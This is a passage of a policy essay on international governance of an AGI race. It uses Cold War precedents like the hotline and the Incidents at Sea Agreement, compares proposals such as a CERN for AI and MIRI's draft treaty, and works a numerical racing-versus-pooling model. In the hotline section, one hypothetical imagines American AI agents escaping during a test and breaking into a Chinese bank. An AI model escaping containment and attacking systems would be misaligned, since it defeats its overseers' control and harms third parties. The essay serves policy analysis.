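The United States and the Soviet Union made similarly modest agreements during their arms race. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took about 12 hours to reach Washington. Two days later, Khrushchev had his offer to remove the missiles read on the radio to save time. A 12-hour delay could have been disastrous if either leader had needed to explain an accident.

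On 20 June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters, which printed typed messages, because the planners thought leaders might misunderstand each other on the telephone. The memorandum's annex specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a backup radio link, the machines and the method of encryption. The link opened on 30 August, ten weeks after the signing. On the same schedule, the AI channel would be working by early December 2026.

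Under the memorandum, the link was for emergencies, which it did not define. The lack of a definition of an AI incident therefore need not prevent a channel from working if leaders can decide for themselves when to use it. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem if each country has a duty to report, because officials will disagree about what they have to disclose. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this problem in September 1971 by agreeing to notify each other of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and start a war.

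The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent planes towards it from an aircraft carrier. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the planes were only going to help the ship. An AI channel could similarly prevent a misunderstanding if American AI agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese bank. Chinese officials might otherwise think that the American government had ordered the attack.

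The hotline did nothing to slow the arms race. The Soviet Union had about 4,000 nuclear weapons in 1963 and about 40,000 by 1986. Both governments could accept the link because they gave up no weapons, revealed no secrets, and could leave a message unanswered. China did something similar in February 2023, when its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

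### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly followed each other at close range, and pilots flew low over the other side's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships two days in a row. A year later a Soviet bomber flew past an American aircraft carrier and crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew. Either navy could have mistaken such an accident for an attack.

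The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement on 25 May 1972 to set rules for encounters between their navies. Ships following others had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews could not point guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships as if to attack, or shine searchlights at their bridges. Pilots could not practise attacks on the other side's ships. The navies reported problems through naval officers at their embassies and met every year to review complaints. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979.

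The agreement did not limit how many ships either side built or where they could sail, and it did not cover submerged submarines, which both navies wanted to keep hidden. It also left legal disputes unsettled, including one over the right to pass through Soviet waters. In February 1988 that dispute led Soviet warships to deliberately bump two American ships in the Black Sea.

Both navies had reason to follow the rules even though they were preparing to fight each other, since neither gained much from an accidental collision. They also did not need inspectors, because a captain could see a gun pointing at his ship, complain, and have his own crew aim its guns back the next day if nothing changed. The understanding on military AI that Bessent described would be much harder to check, because a country under attack cannot see whether a person or a machine chose the target.

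Unlike a complaint about a ship, a report of an AI accident can also harm the country that makes it, because explaining what went wrong might mean revealing what its best model can do or how weak its security is. If the accident happened inside a laboratory and harmed nobody abroad, the country would be strongly tempted to say nothing, since its rival might never find out. A country is more likely to give a warning when an AI system has already reached the other country's networks, because staying silent would make it look guilty.

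Supporters of the dialogue can hope that small agreements will lead to larger ones. Less than two months after signing the hotline memorandum, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on long-range missiles. The small agreements may have helped, but the Cuban crisis and years of separate negotiations gave the governments other reasons to sign. The larger agreements also restricted things that a rival could detect from outside, such as explosions and missile silos, whereas the speed of automated research inside an AI company is much harder to observe.

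## What the cases share, where they differ, and why they are hard to evaluate

The September 2026 agreement between the United States and China leaves almost everything about its incident channel unspecified. Most other proposals for managing the competition also have gaps, though in different places. The table compares seven of them on five basic questions. "Stated" means the proposal gives a definite answer, even a bad one, and "partly" means an important piece is missing.

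| | Who takes part | What members build or forbid | What happens to outsiders | Who checks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 commission's AGI programme | Partly: American companies, but no lead agency | Stated: AGI | Absent | Absent: there is no agreement to check | Partly: public contracts, but no budget |
| CFG's European laboratory | Stated: EU members, Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Stated: trustworthy frontier models | Partly: other countries can join later | Partly: expert boards review the laboratory itself | Stated: €30–35 billion over three years |
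| Brundage's 5-4-5 plan | Partly: China's role is open | Partly: civilian AI beyond human level, with military work undecided | Partly: legal at first, unclear later | Partly: security tests inside, spying outside | Partly: members contribute chips, but there is no budget |
| MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI | Stated: nine founders | Stated: AGI, with a limit on other large training runs | Stated: profits for those who comply, loss of AI trade for those who don't | Partly: founders can shut down the project's data centres | Partly: members and investors own shares |
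| MIRI's draft treaty | Stated: a coalition led by the United States and China | Stated: no training above 10²⁴ operations | Stated: no AI chips, and possible disruption | Stated: American and Chinese inspectors and a technical body | Partly: its designers admit the loss of the American lead |
| The employees' letter | Partly: the American government and unnamed partners | Partly: tools for slowing research, but no speed | Absent | Absent | Absent |
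| The US-China dialogue | Stated: two governments | Partly: talks and an incident channel | Absent | Absent | Absent |

No government has adopted any of the three plans with the most complete rows, but the United States and China did accept the dialogue, whose row is one of the emptiest. A government risks little by agreeing to something that does not yet commit it to anything definite.

All seven proposals need something from the United States, since even a European laboratory would run mostly on American chips. The five proposals to build or forbid AI also depend on computing power, which their members would have to buy, pool or count. Only MIRI's treaty and the dialogue include China from the start.

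The proposals differ greatly in what would happen if they failed. If nobody used the incident channel, both countries would be roughly where they are now. A European laboratory that never caught up would mostly have wasted money. But if a joint project broke up after its members had shared their best methods, each could use what it had learned from the others to race faster than before.

### Choices that the plans leave open

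Brundage lists nine choices that his own definition of a CERN for AI does not settle:

- the project's basic goals
- how many countries take part, and which ones
- what companies and countries get for joining
- whether it is a government agency, a non-profit organisation or something else
- how it makes large and small decisions
- whether it starts from scratch or builds on existing companies
- how far it replaces other AI development
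- the order of the steps
- how anyone makes money from its inventions

Even if each choice had only two options, there would be 512 possible organisations with the same name. RAND's five concepts and the Simon Institute's 14 proposals cover only a few of them. A single choice, such as whether to replace existing companies or work alongside them, can also reverse an organisation's effect on the race.

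Brundage's 5-4-5 plan settles the goal, the order of the steps and the use of existing companies. It partly answers the questions about membership, incentives and outside development, but leaves the legal form and voting rules open. He also leaves the question of selling the inventions to the reader, writing that he ran out of steam after about 10,000 words.

He concludes that a CERN for AI has a low "policy readiness level", a phrase that echoes the scale engineers use to rate how close a technology is to practical use. When someone asked him after a lecture at Berkeley why the idea was controversial, he said that it went against some people's interests. He later decided that the main obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that companies and governments would have reason to join. A detailed plan may achieve less than he hopes, because it would also show each party what it stood to lose.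 The Baruch Plan set out its steps in some detail, and their order gave the Soviet Union reasons to refuse.

### Forecasts that nobody can check yet

Even a complete plan's usefulness can depend on when AGI arrives. A European laboratory that needed five years to reach the frontier would have plenty of time if AGI arrived in 2047, the median date in the 2023 survey of experts, but would be too late if it arrived by 2030.

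The speed of change after AGI also matters. Rendall and colleagues report that more than half of the experts in that survey saw at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Five years at ten times the present speed would bring 50 years' worth of change, possibly while the temporary rules in MacAskill's draft treaty were still in force.

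A plan can depend less on forecasts if it takes effect only when a specified event occurs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of earlier treaty proposals, recommends a conditional treaty, under which governments would restrict AI development only once systems showed particular dangerous abilities. Governments could sign it without agreeing on when those abilities would appear. But they would have to agree on how to test for them, and a company or country whose systems were close to the treaty's limit would have a reason to dispute the results.

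### How people who agree on the logic can disagree on the answer

A small calculation shows how much can depend on one forecast. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a country has to choose between racing and trying to pool development with its rival. A safe win is worth 1 to it, a rival's safe win 0.4, a safe shared outcome 0.9 and a catastrophe 0. If the country races from the start, it has an 80% chance of winning, provided there is no catastrophe. If it tries pooling and the attempt fails, it has to race, and the lost time reduces that chance to 50%. A race causes a catastrophe with probability r, and a joint project with probability r/4.

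Take r = 20%:

- Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.704.
- Pooling that holds is worth 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.
- Pooling that fails is worth 0.8 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.56.

If p is the chance that pooling holds, the attempt is worth 0.855p + 0.56(1 − p). This is more than 0.704 when p is greater than 0.144/0.295, or about 49%. For any r, pooling is better when

p > 0.18(1 − r) / [0.9(1 − r/4) − 0.7(1 − r)]

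| Risk of catastrophe in a race (r) | Value of racing | Value if pooling holds | Value if pooling fails | Chance of holding needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.836 | 0.889 | 0.665 | 76% |
| 20% | 0.704 | 0.855 | 0.560 | 49% |
| 40% | 0.528 | 0.810 | 0.420 | 28% |

Suppose two officials both think a joint project with China would have a 40% chance of holding. If one puts the risk of a race at 5% and the other puts it at 40%, the first should choose to race and the second should try the joint project, and neither would be reasoning badly. They could argue for hours about whether China would keep its word without noticing that they agree about that and disagree about the danger of AI.

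The threshold also depends on other inputs. If a joint project were no safer than a race, pooling would need a 90% chance of holding, whatever r is. If a failed attempt set the country back less, so that it still won 70% of the time afterwards, the threshold at r = 20% would fall from 49% to 24%. This is a good argument for Brundage's suggestion that companies start by contributing 1% of their computing power, because they would lose little if the others backed out.

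### Choosing precedents after the fact

Nobody has managed a race to superintelligence before, so people argue from other technologies. They often know what they want to recommend before they choose the comparison. Besides CERN, Brundage mentions Intelsat, the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. ITER's members include the United States, China and Russia, so a supporter could cite it as proof that rivals can build something together. A critic could use its delays to argue that such projects are too slow for AI. The members signed the agreement in 2006 and expected to switch the reactor on in 2016, but the current plan is to begin research in 2034.

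People can also draw opposite lessons from the same fact. Private companies developed frontier AI, whereas governments developed the atomic bomb. Brundage thinks this may help AI proposals avoid the fate of the Baruch Plan, because the people involved have different incentives and ways of thinking. But private ownership makes the technology harder for a president to hand over. Both points are reasonable, and the history of the bomb is not enough to judge which matters more.

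A longer list of cases should make it harder to choose only those that support an argument. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) list 42 arms-control agreements and declarations going back to 1868 in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They find no clear example of major powers accepting verified limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

That finding depends on the definition of the category. It excludes the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, the most powerful weapons of their day, but had no inspections. It also excludes the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which had strict inspections but let both sides keep other missiles that could do much the same job, and the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members already had nuclear weapons or relied on allies that did. Each exclusion makes sense, but enough conditions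 can exclude any case, and a supporter of an AI treaty could drop conditions until several cases fitted.

Some of the list's entries are also doubtful. It gives satellites and other remote monitoring as the means of checking the Biological Weapons Convention, which the article itself describes as having no verification provisions. It gives the same means for New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, but that treaty also allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year, so great powers have accepted more inspectors than the list suggests. The main finding probably still holds, because New START limited weapons that both countries already had in large numbers. But the list leaves out proposed agreements that states rejected, such as the Baruch Plan, so it cannot show how often attempts at arms control fail.

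### What would have happened otherwise

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that by the 1970s there might be 15 to 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Today there are nine. Supporters of an "IAEA for AI" could credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with the difference, but nobody can observe how many countries would have nuclear weapons without the treaty.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give several other reasons for countries' restraint. The superpowers protected allies that went without the bomb and threatened countries that tried to build one. They also divided much of the world between them, which reduced conflict between countries with and without the bomb. Later, many governments came to see nuclear weapons as something respectable countries did not acquire. If American protection was the main reason for restraint, an AI treaty that copied the nuclear treaty's terms but offered no protection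 would probably fail.

The same problem affects judgements about plans that nobody has tried. Brundage admits that his project could turn into a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, but replies that people should compare it with the present course, not with an ideal. That is fair, but supporters and critics expect different things from the present course. Someone who expects a catastrophe will accept a lot of bureaucracy that would seem a pure loss to someone who thinks companies will solve the problem of control by themselves.

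### Proposals that change what they predict

A proposal can also change the behaviour its success depends on. A false report that China is racing can help start a real race, and a prediction that cooperation will fail can discourage people from trying it. According to Chatham House, the race for supremacy is already blocking the creation of institutions to manage shared risks. If so, the lack of such institutions is poor evidence that governments would reject them under calmer conditions.

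Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar problem with caps on AI development. Suppose one developer is pulling so far ahead that its rivals are losing hope of catching up. A cap would stop the leader and keep the others close behind. More competitors would be within reach of a breakthrough, and each would have a stronger reason to cheat. Inspectors who planned for the amount of cheating they had seen without a cap would be unprepared.

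Some proposals depend on changing how governments behave. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* suggests that European states form an open coalition early and announce in advance what would make them act against a dangerous project. It argues that this could persuade reluctant governments to cooperate. The plan might work, but it would be hard to test. If the coalition persuaded nobody, the plan's supporters could say that too few states had joined or that they had joined too late.

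### Proposers with a stake in the answer

Many of the people who know enough to design these plans have worked for the companies involved. Brundage writes that he left OpenAI partly to change his biases and incentives. He regrets attributing opposition to a CERN for AI to self-interest, because he thinks it is bad form to dismiss other people's opinions as bias, and because some versions could benefit the industry. He was also considering founding an organisation to make the idea more ready for use, which would have given him a professional stake in its success.

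An Anthropic employee wrote *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* in a personal capacity and discloses the job. Knowing this, readers might ask whether the restraint would bind Anthropic as tightly as its competitors. Researchers at universities and think tanks have interests too, since they may have spent years on one idea. Robert Trager, who worked with Emery-Xu and Jordan to compare the options for governing AI, works at the Oxford institute that published the blueprint for bridge powers.

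Excluding everyone with a stake would leave few people who understand how frontier AI companies work. But readers can give more weight to claims that outsiders can check, and to proposals that would require the proposer to give something up.

### Two attempts at a systematic comparison

Emery-Xu and colleagues sort ways of governing AI into nine types, based on who would enforce the rules and when. The enforcers could be professional bodies, states or international organisations, and they could act while developers are building a technology, as it spreads, or when people use it. The researchers then look for weaknesses in each type, as a suspicious government would.

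They think professional bodies are too weak. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms, and those rules shaped the field. But peer pressure works badly when breaking the rules could make a company rich or a country powerful. National laws can govern how people use AI, but they do less to stop a race between states.

For AI with military uses, that leaves a few international options. The one that seems most feasible to the researchers is a club modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few powers would keep the most advanced AI, agree on rules for using it, stop it from spreading and share the benefits with everyone else. This would require little of the United States and China, but it would be enough only if the danger levelled off, so that members no longer gained by cutting corners. Limits on AI, checked by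 inspections, would deal with more dangers but have no clear precedent. An international monopoly would need less intrusive inspections but might concentrate power. A single country or company might also come to dominate AI without any agreement. The researchers still conclude that it is too soon to say which of the three agreements is most feasible.

These comparisons treat a "CERN for AI" as an international monopoly, which most versions are not, so they would be of little help to a government deciding whether to fund a European laboratory. Their assessments of feasibility also rest largely on precedent, which favours whatever great powers have done before.

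*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) compares three strategies: cooperative regulation that favours trustworthy developers, a race led by the United States or its allies, and a global moratorium. It is more open to racing than *The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke also co-wrote. Which strategy it favours depends on how hard it is to make powerful AI do what its makers intend, and on how soon AI could fully replace a remote worker. Its results, in simplified form, are as follows.

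| | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control is easy | Race, or a moratorium if the time is extremely short | Cooperative regulation | Cooperative regulation |
| Control is moderately hard | Race or moratorium | Stronger forms of cooperative regulation, or sometimes a race | Cooperative regulation |
| Control is very hard | Moratorium | Mostly a moratorium | Cooperative regulation |

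Martin and colleagues also consider how easily a country could switch strategies. It could tighten cooperative regulation into a moratorium, but a race would damage the trust needed for either. They suggest that a country in doubt start with the more flexible strategy.

The table is easy to misuse. It assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no prior preference between them. Its entries are the researchers' judgements, not the output of a probabilistic model. A government also has to choose without knowing which row it is in. If it thinks control is equally likely to be easy or very hard, it cannot just use the middle row, because the mistakes are not equally bad. Racing when control is very hard could be fatal, while an unnecessary moratorium would mainly delay the benefits of AI. This favours a moratorium more than the table suggests. But Martin and colleagues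 warn that a moratorium that slowed only the most careful developers could be worse than none.

They also rank the strategies by how easily campaigners could get governments to adopt them, with cooperative regulation first, racing second and a moratorium last. They base the ranking partly on the safety institutes and international summits of the time. Seven months later, the White House published a plan called "Winning the Race". Such rankings can become outdated much faster than the arguments for and against each strategy.

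### When vagueness helps

Supporters of unfinished plans can reply that diplomacy usually starts with vague agreements. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not require them to cut any chemical. Two months later, scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The convention then gave governments a place to negotiate the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which added binding cuts, including a halving of the main chemicals responsible.

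Starting with a vague goal can also lead to a long delay. The 1992 climate convention aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous". Governments took until 2015 to write a temperature goal into a treaty.

Waiting for a complete plan also has risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that rules written early may address the wrong dangers, while rules written late may have to restrain people who already have the technology and do not want to give it up. They also think that states will accept limits more readily while they are unsure who will win, since any of them might need protection if it loses. A vague agreement reached early might therefore be more useful than a precise one reached after the United States or China has pulled far ahead.

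Vagueness stops being useful when a party has to give up something it cannot get back, such as the secrecy of its data centres or several months of its lead. It also becomes dangerous when the parties rely on different readings of the same words. The United States and China use different names for their talks, so China could see American silence after a serious accident as a broken promise.

Threats pose a similar problem. The European coalition in *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* would announce "ambiguous but justifiable" thresholds for acting against a project. An unclear threshold might make a rival cautious about a wider range of projects, but a government that wants to avoid a confrontation needs to know which projects to stop.

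### What a proposal has to specify

Nobody can judge a proposal properly until it answers these questions:

- Which states and companies have to join, and does the plan go ahead if the United States or China refuses?
- What may members and outsiders build? The limit has to be something that another party can measure, and someone needs the power to change it as algorithms improve.
- Who can order work to stop, and by what vote?
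- How long would it take to discover a violation and respond to it, and how long would the violator need to gain a dangerous capability?
- What would each party have left if the agreement collapsed halfway?
- Who pays for the first few years, and what do companies and countries get in return?
- Which forecasts does the plan depend on, and what evidence would lead its supporters to abandon it?
- What is the first step from the present situation?

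Emery-Xu and colleagues would require any inspected agreement to cover how long detection, enforcement and breakout take, what would happen if the agreement collapsed, and how to reach it from the present. If inspectors need three months to find a hidden training run and governments need another two to stop it, the agreement protects its members only if breakout takes more than five months. If better algorithms shortened breakout to four months, the same inspectors and penalties would no longer be enough.

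A fully specified plan may still be bad, but people can find its faults before anyone depends on it. For example, they can find faults in the voting rule in MIRI's draft treaty, whereas the employees' letter has no voting rule to examine.
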